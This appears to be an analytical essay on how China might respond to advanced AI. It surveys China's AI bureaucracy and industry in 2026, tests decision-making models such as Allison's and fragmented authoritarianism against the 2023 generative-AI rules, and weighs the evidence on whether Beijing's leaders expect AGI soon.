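# How China and other major states would respond to advanced AI: competing models of state decision-making and industrial policy

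## Background: who decides in China and how its AI industry stands

Governments must consider that AI systems may soon match or exceed skilled people at most mental work. What would a major state do if its leaders concluded that this was near? The question is most pressing for China, which has the strongest AI companies outside the United States. China's leaders deliberate in private, so analysts infer an answer from what officials publish, who holds money and authority, and how Beijing has treated earlier technologies. Analysts draw very different conclusions from this evidence.

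Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most mental work, or that people widely expect to do so soon. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. Chinese laboratories tend to define AGI by its use, as a system "smart enough to do human work", according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the July 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI". Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion would be rapid, self-reinforcing progress once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Compute is the processing power available to train and run models. An open-weight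 model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can run or modify it.

### Who decides

China's ruling Communist Party is more powerful than its government. Xi Jinping leads the Party, and below him the Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee decide the most important questions. Premier Li Qiang heads the State Council, which is the government's cabinet. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the AI bureaucracy, Sheehan explains that the Party controls state bodies through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside them.

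The Party's central commissions sit between the top leaders and the ministries, and each directs one field of policy across the whole government. Several use a ministry or agency as their office. The Party revived the Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023, with Standing Committee member Ding Xuexiang as chair and the science ministry as its office. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is likewise the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi once chaired and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. Xi chairs the commission for finance and the economy. The commissions give direction and approval. The State Council issues the large development plans, and the ministries, the planning commission and the CAC issue almost all of the AI regulations.

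The division of powers below is Sheehan's, apart from the last row, which rests on what Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai.

| Body | What it controls | Leading figures |
|---|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry | Money and compute: public funding, the national computing network, data policy | Zheng Shanjie, its head; Ding Xuexiang and He Lifeng above him |
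| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research money: major national projects, plans for technologies that foreign suppliers could cut off | Yin Hejun, minister; Ding Xuexiang |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial uses of AI, technical standards, certification | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing |
| CAC | Licences: registration and testing of models before release | Cai Qi |
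| Ministry of State Security | Security: foreign intelligence, and a part in testing for software vulnerabilities | Chen Yixin, minister |
| Provinces and cities | Local money, premises, some compute | Provincial and city leaders |

The NDRC's role in AI policy is less certain than a table can show. After ChatGPT exposed how far China had fallen behind, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, but it never announced this. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair runs a working group to do so but cannot confirm it, and he calls parts of his own map informed speculation. The leadership could again move the central role in AI policy without telling the public, which makes Beijing's response to advanced AI harder to predict.

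No single agency is in charge of chip policy. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) plans how to replace foreign technology, and the Ministry of Commerce handles export controls. Graylin and colleagues expect the government to work with the manufacturer SMIC and with Huawei and other chip designers to allocate advanced production capacity.

Ding appears to be the official most involved across science, finance and chips. He oversees the science commission, the NDRC and the finance ministry. Trivium China, a consultancy, reported that state television showed him touring Huawei's chip research laboratory in May 2026. On 13 October he discussed AI development and governance with foreign business leaders, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). A week later the state inaugurated the China National Data Group, a company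 meant to develop data resources and support the country's AI ambitions, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026).

Ministries often act jointly. The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued the first policy opinions on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), according to Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026). The education and commerce ministries joined those three bodies in signing MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. Signing jointly lets bodies with different aims influence the same text. The CAC's main concern has been political control of online content, while the NDRC's is growth.

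The Ministry of State Security treats AI as a threat. Its head, Chen Yixin, wrote in a September 2026 article that hostile forces were using AI against China's political security, and he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, as grave risks to critical infrastructure, according to an AFP report carried by Shorouk News (*رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر*).

Provinces and cities compete for AI firms by offering office space, quick logistics, limited compute and access to local leaders, which is often the most valuable of these. One park outside Beijing gives its companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, according to enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of New York Times reporting. Graylin and colleagues found that superiors assess regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A mayor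 whose career depends on those measures has good reason to keep a promising laboratory in town, even if Beijing would prefer otherwise. This competition also produces waste. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), says that local governments raced to build data centres with little regard for demand, and that central planners now want to decide where the capacity goes.

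### The industry in late 2026

China's industry ministry (MIIT) counts more than 6,600 AI companies and puts the industry's size above 1.2 trillion yuan (about $180 billion), according to TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*. Very few of these companies build leading general models. Exhibitors at the 2025 Shanghai conference showed more than 100 models, but the number had fallen dramatically by 2026, according to Graylin and colleagues. The best Chinese models still trail the best American ones.

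The large platforms have customers, cloud services and revenue from other businesses. Alibaba develops the Qwen models and Tencent the Hunyuan models, and both companies are listed in Hong Kong (Kong and Li 2026, *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*). ByteDance, the privately held company that created TikTok, offers the Doubao models. Alibaba also designs its own AI chips and has kept some of its models closed. Laboratory heads told Graylin and colleagues that keeping models closed was a business decision and that no official had pressed them to stop publishing weights. However, Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that the authorities were considering export restrictions on advanced models.

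The specialist laboratories are younger and depend on investors:

- Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters it was the largest open model in the world by that count, according to Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Moonshot is preparing to sell shares to the public.
- Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, brought out GLM-5.2 shortly before the same conference and has trained a version of it on Huawei chips. It is already a listed company and plans to spend the proceeds of a domestic listing on its pursuit of AGI, Semafor reported.
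- MiniMax, also listed, develops general models and competes with the others on price. Its shares and Zhipu's fell in September when DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, a cheap and capable model, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

DeepSeek, the best known of them, shows how hard it can be to say whether a Chinese laboratory is private. For years its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and refused outside money. He changed course in 2026 to pay for computing capacity and better staff benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. The first round raised more than $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. Liang put in about $3 billion himself and kept control by steering most outside investors into a partnership he manages. The government-backed National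 Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund at one stage planned to lead the round but ended up investing about $150 million directly, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. On those figures, it holds roughly 0.3 per cent. But it was the only outside investor to receive voting rights and avoid a five-year ban on selling, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, though Reuters could not verify these terms.

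A second round that autumn raised about 100 billion yuan, or $15 billion, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the largest investors. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found that company records also list two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom. Before this round closed, Graylin and colleagues had called DeepSeek partially state-owned, and they thought its valuation rested partly on an expectation that the state would back it. Their account is accurate but incomplete, because the reported terms leave Liang in charge and the state fund ended up with a much smaller part than it had sought.

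Huawei supplies the leading domestic alternative to Nvidia's chips. It expected about $12 billion in revenue from its Ascend AI chips in 2026, according to EM360Tech (2026), which cites Reuters. At the Shanghai conference it showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 chips into one large computer. The system is due to be fully available in the last quarter of the year. Graylin and colleagues expect the first users to be Huawei itself, state-backed clouds, telephone companies and state-owned enterprises, because independent laboratories with reliable access to Nvidia chips would rather keep using them.

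The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a prominent state-backed institute that trains its own open-weight models, the InternLM family, and runs OpenCompass, a platform for testing models from many developers. It also does commercial work. There is little public evidence that it can compel Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release.

Public money supports China's whole AI industry, though on a smaller scale than private investment in the United States. Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to enikos.gr. Private investors in the United States put $285 billion into AI in 2025 alone. The Chinese figure leaves out tax breaks, cheap computing and government purchases, so the two sums do not measure total support.

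### The main policy documents

China has no comprehensive AI law. The CAC and other authorities regulate particular technologies through separate measures, as The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* explains. Four documents matter most for what follows:

- July 2017, New Generation AI Development Plan. The State Council made AI a national priority, and MOST led a period of heavy investment and minimal regulation, in the description of the Carnegie Endowment (2025).
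- July 2023, Interim Measures for generative AI services. The CAC and its partner ministries set rules for public services that generate text, images and other content.
- August 2025, AI Plus opinions. The State Council launched a programme to spread AI through industry, services and government; in November 2026 the NDRC promised to deepen it in the years to 2030, according to People's Daily's *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026).
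- March 2026, 15th Five-Year Plan. The term AI appears 52 times in this outline of policy to 2030, against six times in its predecessor of 2021, by the count of the economist Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina's forum.

### Five models of the response

There are five competing models of how China or another major state would respond if its leaders believed advanced AI was close. In the mobilisation model, the state would pool firms, chips and researchers in one centrally directed national project. In the industrial-policy model, the state would keep many competing firms, support them with money and infrastructure, and push for AI to be used throughout the economy. In the chip-constraint model, what the state could do would depend more on its supply of advanced chips than on political will. In the pre-release testing model, regulators would play the central role by requiring tests and approvals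 before AI models reach the public. In the strategic-rivalry model, the state would direct its response at its rival, through copying, espionage, sabotage, threats or negotiation.

Each model has to cover timing (when the state acts and what would persuade it to), competition (how it competes at home and abroad), and governance (what rules it imposes on its own developers or accepts from others). Two models can be alike on one of these and differ on another. For example, a mobilising government and one that relies on industrial policy might both act early, but the first would merge laboratories that the second would leave to undercut each other on price.

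## How political scientists explain a state's decisions

Any forecast of how China would respond to advanced AI depends on assumptions about how governments make decisions, which analysts seldom state. Two analysts can agree about China's chips, money and laboratories and still expect different responses, because one assumes that a leader chooses a strategy while the other assumes that ministries carry on with their usual work. Political scientists have debated these models since the 1960s, first for the United States and the Soviet Union and later for China.

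### Allison's three models

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy answered with a naval blockade. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) explained that choice in three ways, each with a different idea of who decides.

In the rational-actor model, the analyst treats a nation as one person with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what would follow from each. The nation picks the option that best serves its goals, so the analyst can work backwards from an action to its purpose. On this account, Kennedy's advisers in the Cuban missile crisis weighed six courses, from doing nothing to invading Cuba, and settled on a blockade because it showed firmness without an attack and left the next move to the Soviet leader, Khrushchev. Under this model, a state would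 respond to a new technology in proportion to the stakes, so one that came to see AI as decisive would act soon and bring its spending, research and diplomacy into line with that belief.

The organisational model treats a state as a collection of ministries, armed services and agencies. Each handles a narrow set of problems by fixed procedures, and leaders can disrupt this work more easily than they can control it. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a small, "surgical" air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Air Force, which already had plans for dealing with the island, drew up a far larger bombardment and told Kennedy that it could promise no more than 90 per cent success with a small strike. Allison says this estimate was false, but Kennedy gave up the small strike partly because of how the Air Force had described it.

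On this model, what a government's organisations are doing today is the best predictor of what the government will do tomorrow, and sharp change comes only after a major crisis. Agencies fit a new technology into their existing work. One of Allison's examples is the Soviet missile-defence system of the 1960s, which Moscow was building while it sought better relations with Washington. Observers who treated the Soviet government as a single actor struggled to find one goal that served both policies. Allison argued that construction continued because the Soviet air-defence force had the budget and the priorities to keep building.

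In the bargaining model, decisions are made by individual officials who share power and honestly disagree. Each official's view of an issue depends heavily on the post he or she holds, and influence depends on formal authority, skill and a reputation for winning. The result may be one that nobody intended. An American committee approved a spy flight over western Cuba on 4 October 1962, but no aircraft completed it until 14 October. In the meantime, the State Department pressed for safer methods while the Air Force and the CIA argued over whose pilots should fly. Allison uses this episode to illustrate how organisations behave, but it illustrates bargaining just as clearly. Faced with a new technology, officials would define it in terms of their own jobs and fight over who should handle it, and the resulting policy would be a patchwork.

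*Rethinking Allison's Models* credits Allison with making explicit the explanations that earlier writers had only implied. But Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, reviewed the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of this work and judged that it neither explained the crisis nor resolved the conceptual problems of the first edition. The models also overlap, and an analyst can usually tell a plausible story with any of them once the outcome is known, so forecasting is a harder test of them than explaining past decisions.

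### Accounts made for China

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg proposed "fragmented authoritarianism" in 1988, mainly from research on China's energy sector. *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (Mertha 2009) restates the idea that agencies and regions carrying out a central policy bend it towards their own aims, so the final policy reflects their interests. Policy therefore changes in small steps. This model resembles Allison's accounts of organisations and bargaining officials, but here the bargaining continues long after a decision, while provinces and ministries carry it out. The Communist Party also controls Chinese officials' careers, whereas Allison thought that American leaders had little control over the rewards and punishments that matter to officials.

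Mertha's revision added officials on the edge of an issue, journalists, and activists in non-governmental organisations, all of whom the original account had left out. His evidence came from three disputes over hydropower and from trade talks with the European Union about child-resistant cigarette lighters. In one dispute, opponents of a dam near an ancient irrigation system replaced the official argument about developing western China with one about protecting cultural heritage. The Cultural Relics Bureau could then join the dispute, with the Ministry of Culture behind it. Allison had placed the press and interest groups in outer circles around the officials who mattered, whereas Mertha showed outsiders changing which officials took part. However, he was writing in 2009, and the Party has come to treat more subjects as sensitive under Xi.

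Scholars disagree about whether China is still fragmented in this way. Brødsgaard, in *Fragmented Authoritarianism or Integrated Fragmentation*, finds widespread agreement among Western scholars that a strong party-state holds the system together while other forces pull it apart. *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism* (2021) observes that Xi has pushed reforms by strengthening the Party centre's power to coordinate, which casts doubt on the older framework. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation* proposes "flexible authoritarianism" for foreign policy, in which top leaders set broad goals and state bodies choose the means within unwritten limits. Its main evidence is the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, so the pattern may not hold for domestic technology policy. Grunberg, who reviewed the concept 30 years after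 it was introduced using the case of China's energy administration, treats the leadership's small coordinating groups as fixes for structural faults in the bureaucracy. The Party's central commissions can support either side. They give the centre more power, but the need for them suggests that ministries don't work together well on their own.

Sebastian Heilmann, a German political scientist, explained China's reforms as the product of policy experiments. The central government lets chosen localities try a measure, watches the results, and then extends, changes or drops it. His evidence ran from the Communists' land reforms before 1949 to the special economic zones, where officials tried out foreign investment and market rules before the rest of the country adopted them. Allison expected organisations to learn slowly and to change sharply only after a crisis, whereas Heilmann saw experimentation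 as part of the state's routine. An analyst using his model would expect Beijing to respond to advanced AI with pilot zones and provisional rules. But *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism* points out that local trial and error was more typical of Deng Xiaoping's era than of Xi's.

In campaign-style enforcement, regulators leave a problem largely alone for years until leaders name it as a target. Agencies then hurry to show results, and the pressure later fades. Scholars developed the idea from drives against crime and pollution. The best-known case in technology is the crackdown on internet companies that began in late 2020, when Chinese authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company linked to Alibaba. Allison's organisational model does not explain this pattern well, because behaviour changes abruptly without an outside crisis. A single rational actor would also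 be unlikely to swing so far between neglect and severity. If AI regulation followed this pattern, enforcement would be light until a scare or a leader's displeasure prompted sudden and perhaps excessive action.

### The generative-AI rules of 2023

The way China made its 2023 rules for chatbots and similar services can be used to test all of these accounts. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes the route from debate to regulation as a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, an event creates a problem. Second, the outlook of Xi and the Party determines what sort of problem it is. Third, scholars, journalists and companies argue about solutions. Fourth, party and state bodies write the rules. Proposals often move back and forth between layers, and Sheehan found that most of the work on AI rules happened in the last two, the public debate and the bureaucracy.

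The event in this case was the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Five days earlier, the CAC had completed rules on "deep synthesis", a Chinese term for media that AI generates or alters. The rules already covered most generated text, images and sound, but CAC officials thought them inadequate because they had written them with deepfakes in mind and the rules applied only to services provided through the internet. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published a draft of new rules under its own name.

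The draft required output to be "true and accurate", but language models sometimes invent facts, and no developer knew how to prevent it. The draft also held providers responsible for the truth and objectivity of training data gathered from millions of websites. A lively public debate followed on how to control content without stifling a young industry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, had worked closely with the CAC on AI rules. Sheehan also names Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Liang Zheng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University as notable voices in China's debates on AI governance.

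In July, several ministries and departments jointly issued the Interim Measures, which Sheehan called "significantly less restrictive" than the draft. Zou and Zhang examine the measures in *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | CAC alone | CAC, NDRC, MOST, MIIT and the education, public security and broadcasting authorities |
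| Scope | Development and use of generative AI products serving the public | Services to the public; research and internal use are exempt |
| Training data | Providers must ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
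| After forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report; no fixed deadline |

The July text kept the requirements that content reflect socialist values and that services able to influence public opinion register and undergo security assessments.

An analyst who treats China as one rational actor can explain the direction of the change. Chinese companies were already behind, and impossible standards would have held them back further. The analyst has more trouble explaining why a government that understood this published the April draft at all. Perhaps the government meant it as an opening position to draw out comments, but that account would fit a strict text and a lenient one equally well, so it explains little.

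The April draft makes more sense as the work of one organisation. The CAC, whose main concern is online content, used tools it already had: the algorithm registry it had created in 2021, the security self-assessment and standard language on political values. Sheehan found that the draft covered almost the same ground as the deep-synthesis rules. In their first meetings with companies about registry filings, CAC officials reportedly showed little grasp of the technical details, which may help explain why the draft demanded that output be true. But routine cannot explain why the demands became weaker in July.

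Bargaining is the natural explanation for the change. The best evidence is that the text moved towards the known interests of the new signatories. These included the NDRC and MOST, which care about growth and research and had signed neither the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms nor the deep-synthesis rules. Before the final text appeared, Sheehan had suggested that MOST might gain influence as regulation reached the training of models. The additional signatures alone do not prove that there was a fight, because the CAC had drafted the two earlier sets of rules by itself and brought in other bodies at the end, which secured their support and helped with enforcement.

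Fragmented authoritarianism predicts much the same bargain, and Mertha's version also draws attention to the scholars and companies. Such outsiders had influenced AI rules before. In 2020 a magazine article showed how delivery apps were pushing riders into danger, and within a year public anger had led to worker protections in the recommendation rules (Sheehan 2024, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*). Tencent helped persuade regulators to write "deep synthesis" instead of the more alarming "deepfakes". But scholars and companies could only argue over how to control content, not challenge the Party's right to control it.

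The word "Interim" in the title suggests experimentation, as does the CAC's habit of issuing a new regulation when the last one proves inadequate. But the CAC was learning from a series of national rules, whereas Heilmann described learning from local governments. The regulation of self-driving cars fits his account better, since local governments have written their own rules.

Campaign-style enforcement explains the 2023 text least well. It explains more of the 2021 rules, to which the authorities added clauses on unfair competition and price discrimination during the crackdown on internet companies. Sheehan expects a hard line and little compromise when Xi intervenes personally, but the July text shows the opposite. The most convincing explanation of the 2023 text is therefore a mixed one, in which the CAC followed its habits in writing the draft, other ministries and outside critics probably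 softened it, and the Party's authority protected the controls on content.

### What the five models of AI response assume

The mobilisation model treats the state as one actor. It assumes that leaders see that AI is decisive, and that companies, ministries and provinces then follow their orders. Allison would have doubted this, because he argued that projects requiring precise coordination between several organisations are unlikely to succeed, and that organisations rarely carry out unfamiliar tasks as leaders designed them. However, China's leaders control officials' careers, and past campaigns show that they can redirect many agencies at once. Allison also allowed for dramatic change after a major crisis, which is what believers in mobilisation usually have in mind. Mobilisation is therefore more likely if Beijing experiences advanced AI as a crisis than if it experiences it as a series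 of product releases.

The strategic-rivalry model also treats each of the two states as a single actor. Its users tend to read an act of espionage or a hostile article as a move by "China" that "America" must answer. Chen Yixin's September 2026 warning about American AI models might express the leadership's settled view, or only the concerns of a minister responsible for security. The organisational and bargaining models both give reasons to expect a security minister to issue such a warning even if the leadership has decided nothing.

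The chip-constraint model borrows from the organisational account the idea that leaders can choose only among the things their organisations are equipped to do. Allison's example was China's entry into the Korean War, which was possible only because Beijing had trained and equipped soldiers it could move to North Korea. Some versions of the chip argument then go back to treating the state as a single actor, by assuming that Beijing would send every scarce chip to its most valuable use. If ministries, telephone companies and provinces instead bargain over the supply, the best laboratory may get fewer chips than national totals suggest.

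The industrial-policy model is closest to fragmented authoritarianism and to the experiments Heilmann describes, because in this model the centre sets a direction and many others compete within it. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls this "managed pluralism" and sums it up with the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. People who hold this view may be too confident that the arrangement will last, since internet companies also prospered for years before the crackdown of 2020.

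People who accept the pre-release testing model expect regulators to respond to a new danger with the procedures they already use, which is almost exactly Allison's organisational model. The April 2023 draft supports this view, but the July text fits it less well because the regulator's first version was changed once the rest of the government became involved.

### Inferring intentions from outside

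Allison had far better evidence than anyone now studying Beijing. Within six years of the Cuban missile crisis, he could use memoirs, official chronologies and participants' recollections. Even so, the memoirs tended to play down bargaining. Published accounts said the Navy had moved the blockade line closer to Cuba on Kennedy's orders. Allison checked this against the times and positions of ships and concluded that the Navy had not moved the line, though he admitted that parts of his reconstruction were speculative. China's leaders release no comparable record of their discussions about AI, so analysts work from speeches, documents, budgets and enforcement.

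Speeches show which aims officials may safely pursue. In 2018 Xi said that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and no ministry has since been free to ignore this. He left the details to policymakers, so the phrase doesn't show how much growth he would give up for safety. The translation is also uncertain, because the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security". A reader who chooses "safety" may see concern about accidents where an official meant political control.

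State newspapers give earlier warning. Sheehan treats the frequency of a term in the official press as a rough sign of the Party's interest. He traced the term "algorithmic recommendation" to a 2017 backlash against ByteDance's news app Toutiao, four years before the rules appeared. But some articles prepare readers for a coming policy and others justify one that officials have already adopted, and readers at the time may be unable to tell the difference.

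Formal documents are more precise. Comparing a draft with the final text shows what changed, and the signatures show which bodies signed it, but neither shows who objected or what they received in return. A published plan also does not guarantee action, so treating one as a decision can be a mistake. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a national AI law that year, and Sheehan thought a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, but no such law has followed.

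Budgets and building projects are harder to fake than policy documents, since they use up money that officials could have spent elsewhere. To avoid relying only on a close reading of policy documents, Yu describes China's power stations, data centres, chips and training of researchers. Spending shows that something is a priority, but it is weak evidence of motive, because the same data centre can train a frontier model, host government records or help a mayor meet a growth target.

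Enforcement shows which rules officials are willing to impose even when doing so has downsides. But it comes late, and one action can fit several motives. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang's argument that Beijing used its crackdown on internet companies to push them towards core technologies, including AI. But Sheehan says that Xi decided to cancel Ant's share sale after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised the government. Both may be right, and the penalties alone don't show how much each motive mattered.

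Secrecy also makes silence hard to interpret, because a leadership with a hidden AI project could keep publishing the same speeches and plans as one without. A large project would probably leave traces in chip orders, electricity use and the movements of well-known researchers, but outsiders could infer its size from these more easily than its purpose.

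## Do China's leaders expect human-level AI soon?

Most forecasts of a sharp turn in Chinese policy, such as a single national project or sabotage of American laboratories, depend on Xi and his colleagues concluding that advanced AI is close and will decide which country is stronger. Until then, ministries and companies would carry on much as they do now. The other models don't depend on leaders reaching that conclusion. Industrial policy makes sense to any government that thinks AI is good for growth, and regulators will test a product they consider risky whether or not it is a step towards AGI. Under the chip-constraint model, leaders' beliefs make little difference if China lacks the chips.

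People in this debate often conflate three beliefs: that AI matters, that AGI is only a few years away, and that the first country to build AGI will win for good. A leader may think AI matters, as railways and electricity did, without expecting AGI soon. He may also expect AGI soon but doubt that the first country to build it will keep its lead, perhaps because he expects to copy its system within a year. Only someone who holds all three beliefs has a strong reason to put other goals aside and race to build AGI. Analysts call people "AGI-pilled" if they expect AI to surpass humans at nearly all mental work within years rather than decades. China's leaders plainly think AI matters, so the dispute is about whether they hold the other two beliefs.

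### The case that Beijing is already committed

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Matthew Johnson (2025) of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, thinks China's leaders have decided to pursue AGI. He starts with the State Council's 2017 plan, which listed theory for "general" AI among its research targets. In October 2018, Xi told the Politburo that AI was a strategic lever in global technological competition and urged scientists to explore its uncharted areas. Local governments then took up AGI by name. Beijing's city government promised in 2023 to explore "new paths toward AGI", Inner Mongolia and Anhui held AGI competitions, and Shanghai listed AGI's subfields in April 2025. The AI Plus opinions set milestones that August for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

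Sceptics usually point to Beijing's enthusiasm for putting AI into factories and hospitals. Johnson replies that this work and frontier research support each other. Applications bring growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs would give China a general system that foreigners couldn't cut off. He is right that spending on applications doesn't show indifference to AGI. But AI Plus isn't strong evidence of commitment to AGI either, because a government interested only in growth would have written much the same text. Some of Johnson's other inferences also stretch the evidence. He thinks Xi's 2018 speech presupposed AGI, although Xi did not use the term, and he treats a claim by Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, that AGI is "a certainty" as a sign of what the Party-state thinks.

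State-backed institutes are stronger evidence. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with support from the city government and the ministries of science and education. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision expert who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, wants to build agents with the core mental abilities of a human. Under his approach, which he calls "small data, big tasks", an agent would learn by acting in an environment, guided by values its designers gave it, instead of learning from enormous quantities of text.

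The largest trial of this idea is in Wuhan, an inland city of heavy industry and universities. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two projects there. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI", which was first supposed to bring AI into the city's industry and research. In November 2022 Peking University opened an institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator". The simulator combines data about individuals, groups and public services into a virtual society of millions of people, which officials could use to try out policies or watch how crowds move. The developers hope that the AI will become more general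 as it learns from the city, and that Wuhan will be a model for the whole country. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation, a central funding body, included such simulations in its guide for AGI research.

Hannas and colleagues conclude that China and the United States are in a race to AGI. Their evidence shows that public bodies will fund AGI research and are trying several routes to it, but it is weaker evidence that China's leaders think AGI is near. A simulator that tracks a city's population would appeal to a government worried about social order even if it never became intelligent. The computing power involved was also modest. Wuhan's AI computing centre had reached 400 petaflops by September 2024, roughly the rated output of 400 Nvidia H100 chips. Zhu himself has called the present AI boom "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance", according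 to Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*.

### The case that it is not

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (September 2025) called the story of a race "powerful, yet misleading" and contrasted Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Early that year, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published an imagined debate on the question between a Believer and a Sceptic, and judged the Sceptic the winner, especially on government policy.

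The Sceptic relies mainly on what the state has paid for. After the 2017 plan, the government spent about $300 million on an AI "megaproject" that became dozens of small research grants. When the industry ministry (MIIT) later offered funding for AGI, it had in mind data centres with 1,024 graphics chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000, and it put AGI on the same list as the metaverse. The Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years was much larger, but the money was for robotics, new materials and drug-making as well as models. Baidu had a demonstration version of its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but waited months for a licence to offer it to the public. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science policy, said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition".

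The Believer answers that Ding was being diplomatic and that caution is compatible with belief, since nobody who thought AGI impossible would fear it. The Believer also points out that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met with Premier Li Qiang and with Xi within weeks of his company's breakthrough. The Sceptic replies that hardware and car makers had the best seats at the meeting with Xi. Liang's talk with Li was about the government's annual work report, which promised wider use of AI models and AI-enabled phones, not a push for AGI.

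Part of the Sceptic's case is out of date. In early 2025 no leading Chinese start-up had a valuation above $3.3 billion, a small fraction of DeepSeek's in 2026. According to a reply published that year in The Wire China, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 shocked people who had mistaken Beijing's interest in deployment for a lack of interest in the frontier. These models are good evidence about the laboratories and their backers, but they don't show what the Politburo expects.

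The Sceptic also makes the questionable assumption that leaders who believed AGI was close would launch a "whole-nation" effort to concentrate chips and researchers. ChinaTalk found no such effort and took this as a sign that China's leaders do not believe AGI is close. The assumption is part of the mobilisation model, and the model's critics reject it. Leaders who believed AGI was close but trusted companies to build it would look, from outside, much like leaders who did not believe it.

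Doubts inside the system are more informative. Fu found that a growing number of Chinese officials, scientists and economists think their country is overdoing AI. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the CAC, said in 2025 that large models were overhyped and still some way from being real tools of production. That July, Xi asked whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He might have meant that AI was one of several industries already at risk of overcapacity, or he might have wanted to concentrate AI work in a few strong places.

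### What officials have said since 2023

The Politburo first used the term 通用人工智能 in April 2023, when it stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence". The term can also be translated as "general-purpose AI", which would fit ChatGPT, then five months old. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that everyone was discussing human-level AI at the time, so the leaders must have been discussing it too. However, a couple of months later, an article in the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, referred to the meeting and explained the term by contrasting general-purpose AI with systems built for one task. It added that general-purpose AI was still at an early stage. State media often explain the leadership's announcements in this way, so "general-purpose AI" is the more likely meaning in 2023.

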